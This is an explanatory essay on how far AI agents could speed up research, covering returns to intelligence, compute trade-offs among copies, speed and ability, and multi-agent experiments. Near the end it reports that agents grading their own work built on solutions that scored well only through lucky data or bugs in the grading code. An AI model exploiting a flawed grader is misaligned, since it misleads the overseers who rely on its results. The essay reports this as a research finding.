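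The best chess programs are rated around 3,600 on computer rating lists, while the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Those lists aren't calibrated against human players, but a 700-point difference would give Carlsen less than 2% of the points, or about one draw and 28 losses in 29 games.

Having more people can partly make up for a gap in ability when the gap is smaller. In 1999 Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by majority vote with advice from several young masters. Yudkowsky reports that the team played far better than any of its members would have alone. Kasparov still won after 62 moves, although he could read the team's public discussions.

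In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Someone who plays five games a day for fifty years plays about 91,000, so the program had more than fifty lifetimes of practice. MIRI takes its success as proof that a machine can quickly pass everything a human civilization has learned about a subject. But AlphaGo Zero could practice inside a computer because a computer can simulate Go perfectly from its rules, and no comparable simulator exists for biology.

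The program's strength came from searching ahead during games as well as from training. DeepMind rated the fully trained program at 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, a difference of more than 2,000 points.

A very high rating also doesn't rule out strange weaknesses. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a top Go program in 14 games out of 15 with a strategy that another program had found by probing it for flaws. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues against ranking all minds on a single scale, and says that excellent performance on one kind of task doesn't show broad ability. Programs have surpassed human ability at chess and Go, but that is weak evidence about how far a general researcher could surpass it.

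### Where better thinking stops helping

In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggests thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence". Just as economists ask what another worker adds when the amount of land or machinery is fixed, one can ask what a smarter mind adds when data or the speed of experiments is fixed.

Some problems have a best answer. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Their program can't lose, so no amount of intelligence will beat it. In Jones's Hex experiments, playing strength rose steadily with computing power and then leveled off once the programs played perfectly. Chess may be close to this point, since tournaments between top programs use unbalanced openings to avoid a long series of draws.

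Chaotic systems are another limit, because small errors in measuring them grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions ten times as precisely keeps the forecast useful for less than a week longer, and another tenfold improvement adds only the same amount. Real weather is harder to predict than this example suggests, since very small disturbances grow faster than large ones, and meteorologists usually put the limit for detailed forecasts at around two weeks. Better methods can still improve forecasts within that limit. In 2023, DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures tested, up to ten days ahead.

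In other fields the information doesn't exist yet. Yudkowsky says that high-energy physics has to wait for particle accelerators, and that doubling astronomers' thinking speed would help little because telescope time is limited. Smarter physicists might still get more out of old data or ask better questions. Yudkowsky also observes that most laboratories close at night so that people can sleep, while nobody would leave a major telescope idle. He concludes that in most fields the researchers' thinking limits progress more than the instruments do. That inference seems hasty, because many laboratory processes, such as growing cells, continue overnight without anyone there.

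### When can thinking replace testing?

*Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft by Cunningham, who co-authored the apple-picking model, describes research as a search over a landscape of possible designs. Researchers learn how good a design is only by trying it, and how much intelligence helps depends on how the results of different designs are related.

On a random landscape, knowing one result doesn't help predict any other. If one compound out of 10,000 works and a laboratory can test one a day, the search takes about 5,000 days on average, and a genius will be no faster than a beginner who keeps track of which compounds have been tested. Cunningham's examples include discovering species and reading a genome.

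On a rugged landscape, each result helps predict only the results of similar designs. A farmer who tries one amount of fertilizer has a good idea of what slightly more would do, but not of what ten times as much would do. A simple rule can make the best guess from neighbouring results, so Cunningham expects greater intelligence to help little here as well.

On a regular landscape, a hidden structure connects distant results. A mind that could use earlier tests to rule out 99.9% of the 10,000 compounds would have only ten left to try. Cunningham says protein folding and the search for candidate drugs have landscapes of this kind.

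It isn't always obvious which kind of landscape a field has. Cunningham lists plant breeding as random, because breeders can just keep the best plants from each crop. But breeders now also use DNA to predict which seedlings will do well. A landscape can look random only because nobody has found its structure, and finding that structure takes intelligence. Cunningham similarly notes that science maps large areas at once, so that Newton's mechanics can predict whether a bridge will be stable before anyone builds it.

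Protein folding is a useful test because Yudkowsky used it in 2013 as an example of a problem that a superintelligence might solve by thought alone, shortly before building molecular machines. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of most single proteins, and it later predicted more than 200 million of them. So thinking, or at least computing, replaced an enormous number of experiments. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over decades, and a drug that starts from one of its predictions still needs years of trials. Designing a working molecular machine is also harder than predicting the shape of an existing protein.

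Amodei expects better minds to get around some of these limits, for example by inventing experiments that give more information in less time. He points out that a small number of people make many of biology's most important discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests high returns to ability. He forecasts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That is only about a tenfold speedup, even though he assumes millions of AI instances, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a human.

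## What does more computing power buy: smarter, faster or more numerous AIs?

Amodei's forecast assumes AI researchers that are more numerous, faster and more able than human ones. Number, speed and ability all draw on the same effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. A developer that increases one often has to accept less of another, and researchers know only roughly how much less.

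### Where copies, speed and ability come from

A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Writing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token of training text. A smaller model therefore needs fewer operations per token, so the same chips can run more copies of it.

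The best model for a given training budget balances the model's size against the amount of training text. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule that both should grow with about the square root of the budget. Suppose a developer gets ten times as many chips for training and ten times as many for running the model. The best model is then 3.2 times as large, so each token takes 3.2 times as much computation. The chips for running it can still generate 3.2 times as many tokens in total, so the developer gets both a better model and more thinking from it.

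Developers who mainly want to run many copies can train a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends (overtraining). Villalobos and Atkinson calculate in *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) that about 16 times as much training compute can cut the compute needed to run a model to a fifth at the same performance. Further savings require much more training compute. Companies seem to be overtraining their models. Ruiloba Portilla finds in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026) that models are shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the recommended size.

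Serial speed is harder to increase than the number of copies. Extra chips let more copies run side by side, but each token a copy generates depends on the ones before it. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates how long one token takes. The chips have to do the arithmetic, read the parameters from memory and exchange results, and every exchange has a fixed delay, however short the message. Because of this delay, operators who spread a model over more chips soon reach a point where they can't make it any faster. Without it, they could keep quadrupling the speed each time they doubled the cost per token.

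Epoch AI finds that, as a rough rule, a model's speed rises with the cube root of memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip reads its memory) and falls with the square root of the model's size. Doubling the speed through memory alone therefore takes eight times the bandwidth, while a model a quarter of the size runs twice as fast on the same chips. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass, can also double the speed at no extra cost.

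Ability comes from larger training runs, or from using more computing power on each task after training. A model that reasons for ten times as many tokens completes a tenth as many tasks on the same chips, and each task takes ten times as long. Running ten attempts in parallel also uses ten times the computing power but adds little delay. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that the more computing power each task uses, the fewer copies a developer can run at once.

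The best model size also depends on how many attempts the model will get at each problem. Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 small models and then trained heavily overtrained ones to test the predictions. With the same computing budget for answering, small overtrained models that made many attempts beat larger ones that made fewer. But all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the test counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which in practice would require a perfect way to pick out the right answer.

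### How much thinking replaces how much training?

The cleanest measurement of this trade between training and search comes from the board game Hex. Andy Jones's programs searched through possible continuations before each move. They had all trained with searches of 64 positions, but in matches Jones varied the search from 1 position to 512. On a 9×9 board, a program with ten times the training compute could play as well with about a fifteenth of the search. If the network stayed the same size, a program that needed to search 512 positions would need about 34 after ten times the training, and two or three after a hundred times, which is close to the minimum of one.

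Jones had expected search to need much less computing power than training to gain the same strength. He settled on the explanation that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all positions.

Search can still be the better use of computing power for a program that won't play much. Suppose training takes as much computing power as a million moves. Cutting it by 90% saves the equivalent of 900,000 moves, but each move then takes 15 times as much computing power. This reduces the total only if the program plays fewer than about 64,000 moves. A large AI workforce would do an enormous amount of thinking, which favours using more computing power for training.

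Even in Hex, the rate at which search can replace training isn't constant. When Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the experiment, weak programs given a tenth of the training needed about 40 times the search to play equally well. Near perfect play, 40 times the training reduced the search needed by a factor of 13, because bigger networks alone couldn't eliminate the last mistakes.

Villalobos and Atkinson expected that, on most tasks, a language model trained with a tenth of the computing could perform as well if it used 10 to 100 times as much computing per answer. If a computer can check answers easily, as with formal proofs, they thought up to a million times as much computing per answer could be useful and could reduce the computing needed for training by a factor of 1,000 or more. Those estimates predate models that reason at length.

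Ruiloba Portilla has newer data from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The best models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that models trained with ten times as many operations reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25-fold, but the token counts give 14-fold. The 14-fold difference looks very close to the Hex result, but each token from a smaller model takes less computing. If model size follows the square-root rule, the weaker models used only four or five times as much computing as the stronger ones. The two groups also differ in age and design, so this is a loose comparison.

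In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens. The trade-off between training compute and reasoning tokens also varied by task. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token, but on tau2-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, the smaller one gained more. On the problems that are hardest for the smaller model, longer reasoning seems to be a poor substitute for more training.

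Different kinds of training may bring different gains. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses a comparison by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on OpenAI's charts for AIME, a mathematics competition. A hundred times as much reasoning raised the score from about 20% to 80%. A hundred times as much reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets rewards for success, raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from reasoning would take 10,000 times as much practice. Epoch AI is reluctant to conclude much from this because the charts have no numbers on the computing axis and the slopes depend on a few points.

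### The Redwood estimate

Greenblatt (2025), in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, offers a single conversion for copies, speed and ability. It applies to software progress after AI systems have taken over AI research. A tenfold gain in effective compute here means that the older methods would have needed ten times the training compute to do as well. Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, guesses that each tenfold gain buys all of the following together:

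| | Tenfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 3 times | about 730 times |
| Serial speed | 1.25 times | 3.8 times |
| Ability | 1.2 standard deviations | 7.2 standard deviations |

The right-hand column applies the left-hand one six times over. The standard deviations refer to ability among people in one profession.

Greenblatt starts from 20,000 copies that think at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. Only a factor of 5 in that speed is faster thinking. Working around the clock adds a factor of 3, and better coordination and handing easy steps to a quicker model add 2 each, which makes 60, rounded down. After a millionfold gain there would be about 15 million copies at 190 times human speed, which amounts to the working time of 2.8 billion people. (Greenblatt rounds up along the way and gets 4 billion.)

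In a profession of 2 million people, the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median. An AI that starts just below the best person and gains 7.2 standard deviations would end up about 6 above them, a larger lead than the best person has over the median.

The evidence for 1.2 standard deviations is thin:

- GPT-4 did about 1 standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams that people also take. The gain was 0.5 on the SAT, 1.2 on the LSAT for law schools and 1.9 in AP calculus. Greenblatt estimates that the two models were 10 to 30 times apart in effective training compute.
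- OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each did about 1 standard deviation better than the one before in programming contests on the site Codeforces, and also on AIME. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1. That o1 had a similar lead over o1-preview is Greenblatt's guess, and both comparisons count only reinforcement learning.
- Among people, a brain 12% larger goes with an IQ about 0.3 standard deviations higher. A tenfold increase is about 20 steps of 12%, which gives 6 standard deviations. If only half of a tenfold gain in training goes into model size, the result is 3.

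The exams and contests measure how well a model answers short questions with known answers, which is a small part of research. The brain-size calculation extrapolates from a weak correlation among people whose brains differ by a few percent to a brain ten times the size. Greenblatt gives it little weight but still raises the estimate because of it and a similar reading of AlphaGo Zero's training curve. If we took the extremes of 1 and 6 standard deviations per tenfold gain seriously, a millionfold gain would add anywhere from 6 to 36 standard deviations.

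None of this evidence supports the figures for copies and speed. GPT-4 cost about 20 times as much per token as GPT-3.5 when it came out, so developers got the extra ability without getting cheaper copies. The figures are roughly consistent with the example of ten times as many chips, which gave 3.2 times the thinking, since 3 times the copies at 1.25 times the speed gives 3.75 times. But that example was about hardware, and software gains may divide differently. Greenblatt calls the whole post speculative and the error bars huge.

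### Rank among professionals

Greenblatt also tries measuring ability by rank. Going from the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 100th-best is a tenfold improvement, and a tenfold improvement on the best person alive would match the best person from ten imagined Earths. On this scale, each tenfold gain in effective compute would improve an AI's rank 20-fold.

A millionfold gain improves the rank 64 million times (20⁶). Starting from tenth place, this would make the AI as good as the best researcher from more than 6 million Earths. In a field of 2 million, that improvement is worth only about 3 standard deviations, much less than 7.2, because each extra standard deviation on a bell curve increases rarity by a larger factor. People at least 3 standard deviations above the median are about 17 times rarer than people at least 2 above, while people at least 7 above are some 770 times rarer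 than people at least 6 above.

So the estimated gain in ability from the same increase in computing power differs by more than a factor of two between the two scales. Greenblatt thinks rank may describe progress better near the top of the human range but understates it further up, because the best Go programs would probably beat the best player from a billion Earths. Neither scale measures how much more research a better mind gets done, and Greenblatt accepts that the benefit might fall off sharply just beyond the human range.

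### Why speed is worth more than copies

With a parallel exponent (λ) of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers makes research only about 5 times as fast. Making each worker 50 times as fast speeds up the research 50 times if it is limited only by thinking. But if a fifth of a project's time goes on experiments that can't be sped up, workers who are 50 times as fast also complete it less than 5 times as fast.

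Whether a laboratory should run its AIs faster depends on how much extra chip time the speed requires. If running each copy twice as fast takes c times as much chip time per token, the same chips can run only 1/(2c) as many copies. The pace of thinking-limited work is then multiplied by 2 × (1/(2c))^λ. At λ = 0.4, doubling the speed is an improvement if c is below about 2.8, but at λ = 0.75, c must be below about 1.26. A laboratory therefore has less reason to prefer a few fast copies to many slow ones when there is less duplication (a higher λ).

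*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 post, uses a thought experiment to argue that speed, numbers and quality together would matter a lot. It compares three companies (an H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI):

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Research staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at today's leading companies | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | Like the world's 100 best |
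| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips × years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers run at 50 times human speed, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. All three companies get the same total computing, so they differ only in labour.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little in its week. The author guesses that NormalCorp would make the same progress in at most a tenth of a year. But the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and the author's best guess is 20-fold. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why returns run out at human speed and talent, since aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than we do could also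 argue that thinking at our speed would gain them little.

The comparison already includes diminishing returns to staff, since the first step multiplies staff by 5 and the second by 50. The two increases are worth about the same if λ is 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The guess of 20 is also well below the speedup for work limited only by thinking. At λ = 0.4, 50 times the speed and 50 times the staff would make such work about 240 times as fast, before counting quality.

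Some commenters rejected SlowCorp, which has 625,000 chips per researcher and can't finish an ordinary training run in a week, as a fair mirror image of AutomatedCorp. One argued that AI companies have adapted their methods to today's ratio of staff to chips, so a company suddenly put in SlowCorp's position would flounder for reasons that don't apply in reverse to AutomatedCorp. The commenter thought the proper comparison was with a SlowCorp from a world that had always worked under such limits, but did not know how well that company would do. This objection seems right and considerably weakens the intuition drawn from SlowCorp, though it leaves open why human speed should be special.

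The author and a commenter also disagreed about computing. The author doubted that labour and chips are in a delicate balance, because progress had continued while the computing available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years. The commenter replied that the relevant measure is the number of experiments close to the size of the leading models, which hadn't grown in the same way. The author answered that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size. The commenter found this plausible, but doubted that anyone could have invented reasoning models by experimenting only on systems as small as GPT-2.

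A third commenter thought the natural way to picture an AI workforce was as more people with more time to think between experiments, and suspected that thinking longer about the next experiment brings quite poor returns. Another expected a speedup closer to 10-fold than 20-fold, because a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. The author had assumed that the AIs think differently enough from one another to avoid this problem.

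## What happens when many AI agents work on the same problem?

Copies of one AI model are good at producing at least one right answer in many attempts, but much worse at identifying which one is right. On research tasks, a few agents that share their results get further than one agent, but in one careful test, adding an eighth agent brought almost no further gain. Part of the reason is that copies of a model tend to have the same ideas, the problem that divided the commenters on AutomatedCorp.

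### More tries at the same question

The simplest way to use many copies of an AI agent is to ask them all the same question. Researchers use "coverage" to mean the share of questions that at least one attempt answers correctly. In 2024 Brown and colleagues measured coverage in mathematics, programming and formal proofs, and found that it kept rising with the number of attempts, roughly as a power law, even when that number was large.

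Later work explains why the share of questions solved rises so slowly with more attempts. On a single question, the risk that every attempt fails drops quickly. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, that risk is about 10% after 22 attempts and 1% after 44. But a test mixes easy questions with hard ones, and the easy ones are solved first. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that the share of unsolved questions can then fall only as n^(−α), where n is the number of attempts and α is small if many of the questions are very hard. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, or about ten times as many at α = 0.3. Questions the model cannot solve stay unsolved however many attempts it makes.

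Extending such a curve beyond the data is also risky. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves that if a model makes n attempts at each question, even unlimited questions don't determine its coverage for more than n attempts. A model that fails a question 100 times might solve it once in ten thousand tries or never, and 100 attempts are too few to tell which.

A laboratory keeps the whole gain from extra attempts if it has an automatic checker, such as Lean for proofs, but it can lose most of that gain if it has to rely on another model's judgement. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 attempts to 16 raised coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, from 60% to 69% on a hard set, but a trained selector chose a correct answer 38% of the time in both cases. Using a larger model to write the attempts added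 2.8 points to coverage but only 0.6 points to final accuracy, which was within the margin of error.

Checking solutions also uses computing power. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of how to divide computing power between writing solutions and having a model check them. By that estimate, a laboratory with ten times the computing power should write about 3.7 times as many solutions and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each.

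### Why votes from copies count for less

Without a checker, the usual method is to let the copies vote, which helps less when they make the same mistakes.

Suppose N copies each estimate a number, with the same typical error, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N times the variance of one estimate. With independent errors it would be 1/N times. So N copies are worth

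N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates, a formula that *Hidden Clones* (2026) credits to Kish (1965).

| Copies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The result never exceeds 1/ρ, however many copies there are. At ρ = 0.3, eight copies provide most of what a million would.

People often apply this formula to votes on right and wrong answers, where it can mislead because it measures how quickly the vote settles, not whether it settles on the right answer. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a committee grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which the typical member is more likely wrong than right. Suppose copies are always right on half the questions and right 60% of the time on the other half. Their errors have a correlation of 0.25, so the formula gives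 at most four effective votes, yet a large enough committee will get every question right. Now suppose they are right 90% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, with all the wrong votes agreeing. The correlation is similar, at 0.27. A single copy gets 65% of the questions right, three voters get 66%, and a very large committee gets only 50%, because it reliably picks the wrong answer on the harder half.

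Measurements suggest that models share many of their mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Some of that shortfall comes from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. In the fitted model, some error remains however large the committee gets.

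Telling the copies to think differently did not fix this in a competition with 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems (Nitarach 2026, *Model Capability Dominates*). Eight copies of an open OpenAI model voted on each answer and solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs. Telling some of them to start with small cases and others to work backwards gave scores between 38 and 40, which is within the normal variation between runs. The competition's hosts found that the same model, given 20 attempts at each problem, got about 45 of the 50 right at least once. The extra attempts explain some of that difference, but wrong answers also got more votes than right ones on some problems.

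### When do teams beat single agents?

Agents can also divide a task and talk to each other. The gains from this often look larger than they are because a team uses more computing power than a single agent. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* notes that Anthropic's team of agents beat a single agent by 90% on its own research test, but used 3.75 times as many tokens.

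Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams given the same total budget. They tested 260 configurations of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six sets of tasks and five ways of organizing the work. (An earlier summary by Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, reports 180 configurations.) The five designs were a single agent, agents working separately, agents reporting to a coordinator, agents debating as equals, and agents with both a coordinator and direct contact with each other.

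| Task | Change from a single agent, worst to best team design |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Research on the web | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

The average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. To make an object in Minecraft, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the object. Teams assigned these steps to different agents, two of which did nothing useful. The teams also spent much of their budget on messages.

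The design in which agents worked separately did worst overall, succeeding on 37% of tasks compared with 47% for a single agent. But that design joined the agents' outputs without voting or choosing the best one, so the result is little evidence of how well repeated sampling works with a good checker.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, and call this their most robust finding. The rule correctly predicted 94% of the cases in the two sets of programming tasks. But the statistical support is weaker than this suggests, because the claim depends on how the single agent's score interacts with the number of agents, and that interaction doesn't clearly hold up under their strictest test. The single agent's score by itself does hold up, but this mostly shows that some tasks are easier than others. Office tasks are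 also an exception, since single agents succeeded on 63% of them and the best team design still did slightly better.

Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine for two Google models. The weaker model did best with seven agents. The stronger one gained little from having more than five when a coordinator directed them, and peaked with fewer agents when they debated as equals. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens when building applications in teams of about eight, though this doesn't measure the quality of the applications. Kim and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may coordinate better.

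### How many agents can a research task use?

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) have come closest to this so far in *AIRA2*, where they tested agents on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best machine-learning model for a given dataset. A score of 70 means the agents beat about 70% of the human entries. When agents shared results, they stored every solution in a common database, and each new attempt modified or combined earlier ones.

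| Set-up | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Four agents, sharing results | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Eight agents, sharing results | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight agents, not sharing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Eight agents, sharing, newer model | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

Four agents reached in 3 hours the score that one agent reached in 24. Taken literally, four times as many agents made progress eight times as fast. That implies a parallel exponent (λ) of 1.5, which is higher than if the agents had duplicated no work. The standard errors are nearly 4 points, so the real speedup could have been closer to fourfold. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that a lone agent gets stuck improving a mediocre solution, while several agents develop a more varied set to choose from.

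Going from four agents to eight added 3 points after 3 hours, but no detectable gain after that. Estimating λ from the first four agents would have given a badly wrong prediction of the effect of adding four more.

Sharing made more difference than increasing the number of agents from four to eight. Eight agents that started each attempt from scratch reached about the same final result as one agent, but sooner.

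Hambardzumyan and colleagues fit the results with a formula for the score s after t hours with N agents:

s / (100 − s) = 0.97 · log(2.63t + 1) · log(4.85N + 1)

The logarithms are to base 10. The formula implies that a laboratory with four times the budget should run twice as many agents for twice as long. It explains 98% of the variation in scores, but much of that variation is over time, and the data cover only four different numbers of agents. The formula predicts a gain of 4 points from going from four agents to eight at 24 hours, but the observed gain was 0.6. The fit is therefore weak evidence that returns to more agents follow a logarithm rather than a power law.

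Each agent also had its own graphics chip, so the computing power for experiments grew with the number of agents. A laboratory that adds agents without adding chips should expect a smaller gain. Similarly, adding agents in *ENPIRE* (2026) greatly shortened the search for a good robot control program, but each agent had its own robot.

Several other experiments use autoresearch, a program that Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. An agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains it for about five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents formed separate teams for the model's architecture, its training schedule and its optimizer (the method that adjusts its parameters). The teams needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took a single agent 65. In a second comparison, the single agent found no improvement in 100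 experiments and never proposed the change that the teams found first.

Counting experiments leaves out the time agents spend on discussion. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026), agents that consulted each other before each experiment completed fewer training runs in the time available.

### Copies with the same ideas

It seems hard to get a wider range of ideas from copies of an agent. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system in which agents carry out post-training, the later stages of training that shape a model's behaviour, for about $12,000. Once the system had removed the practical obstacles to running experiments, the clearest remaining limit was the diversity of the agents' ideas.

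In one experiment described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, each agent in a group could create anything impressive, and more than half built either a compiler or a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images by simulating light). They could talk to one another but still made similar choices and ran into similar failures. In the earlier toy example, a hundred researchers picking at random tried 63 ideas, but a hundred agents that behaved like these would try far fewer.

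Copies also have trouble combining their work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours. With two older models, the share of proposed code changes that were merged into the shared program fell steeply as the groups grew. A group of 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 changes, and most were never merged. Newer models merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the newest model, both shared files and merged their work. All the games were bad, so better coordination hadn't yet led to a better product. But the improvement from one model to the next suggests that λ for AI agents could rise over time.

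Coordination is less of a problem when the work divides easily. Anthropic also had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 software projects, and they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. They found flaws at a roughly constant rate throughout the run, with no sign of diminishing returns. Agents working independently found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, but they were limited to part of the code. Within that part, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. Each method found flaws that the other missed, and they had only 12 in common.

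### Do agents keep improving on longer projects?

In late 2024, METR compared AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning research tasks. Given two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents used the extra time to make more short attempts, and only the best attempt counted, so their gains slowed as gains from repeated sampling do.

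Cunningham and Shetty think these results roughly fit their apple-picking model, because the agents start fast and then level off. The models METR tested are now very old, and people would need much longer to overtake current ones. The RE-Bench results don't show whether current agents still level off, so more recent runs are better evidence.

Karpathy's own autoresearch run lasted about two days. The agent tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by about 11%. It therefore kept about one change in 35, and each kept change saved a little over half a percent on average. Most of the kept changes adjusted settings, and some only changed the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. A gain from a new seed is luck, and an agent that makes 700 comparisons will keep some changes by chance.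 Karpathy nevertheless says that the improvements are real and add up, and that he had missed them when tuning the program by hand.

Reliable grading matters more as runs get longer. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues let eight agents grade their own solutions, the agents scored 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With a fixed, hidden test, eight agents improved from 71.8 at 24 hours to 76.0 at 72. The self-grading agents were building on solutions that looked good only because of lucky data or bugs in the grading code.

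The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train GPT-2 quickly, lets us compare agents with a whole community of people. By early 2026, 77 records had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, an average reduction of about 4.4% per record. Contributors had credited AI systems with helping on four recent records, including the two savings of about 1% mentioned earlier. One of those came from replacing slow loops with faster library functions, and the other from merging two operations on the chip.

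Comparing the agents with the average is unfair, because gains were easier to find when the early records were set. A better comparison is with human records from the same months. But people were still finding new ideas at that stage, and in January 2026 one person introduced a new attention mechanism (the part of a language model that relates words to one another).

Simple changes can also be valuable when a program can score a great many of them. In 2025, Google's AlphaEvolve, which generates and tests variants of computer programs, sped up an important routine used to train the company's Gemini models by 23%.

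### More runs or a better model?

On the Kaggle competitions, replacing Gemini 3.0 with Gemini 3.1 helped far more than going from four agents to eight. Eight agents on the newer model scored as high after 3 hours as eight on the older model did after 24. The fitted formula predicts that about 66 agents on the older model would match the newer model's score at 24 hours. But only up to eight agents were tested, and the formula already overstated the gain from going from four to eight, so possibly no number of agents would be enough. The newer model may also have seen more of the winning solutions during training, because many are public.

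Nitarach's mathematics runs were limited to five hours on a single chip. With eight attempts per problem, the larger of two OpenAI models solved 39.3 problems on average and the smaller one 31. Increasing the smaller model's attempts to 32 lowered its score to 26, because each attempt had less time. Extra attempts can therefore lower the score when they share a fixed amount of computing power, but 32 full-length attempts might have done better than eight.

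There is also evidence that more runs help. According to the competition's hosts, 100 attempts by the larger model, which anyone could download, included a right answer to about 49 of the 50 problems, while the best entry solved 46. With a checker that always picked out the right answer when there was one, those attempts would have beaten every competitor.

Olympiad problems have known solutions that take a talented teenager a few hours, so it isn't surprising that a good model can solve them. Open problems are a harder test. Cunningham and Shetty quote Terence Tao's early 2026 account of the problems left by Paul Erdős. AI had helped to solve about fifty of them, mostly the easiest, and around six hundred remained. After the first rush, people were making progress on only one or two at a time. Tao expected a few more to be solved after the next big advance in the models.

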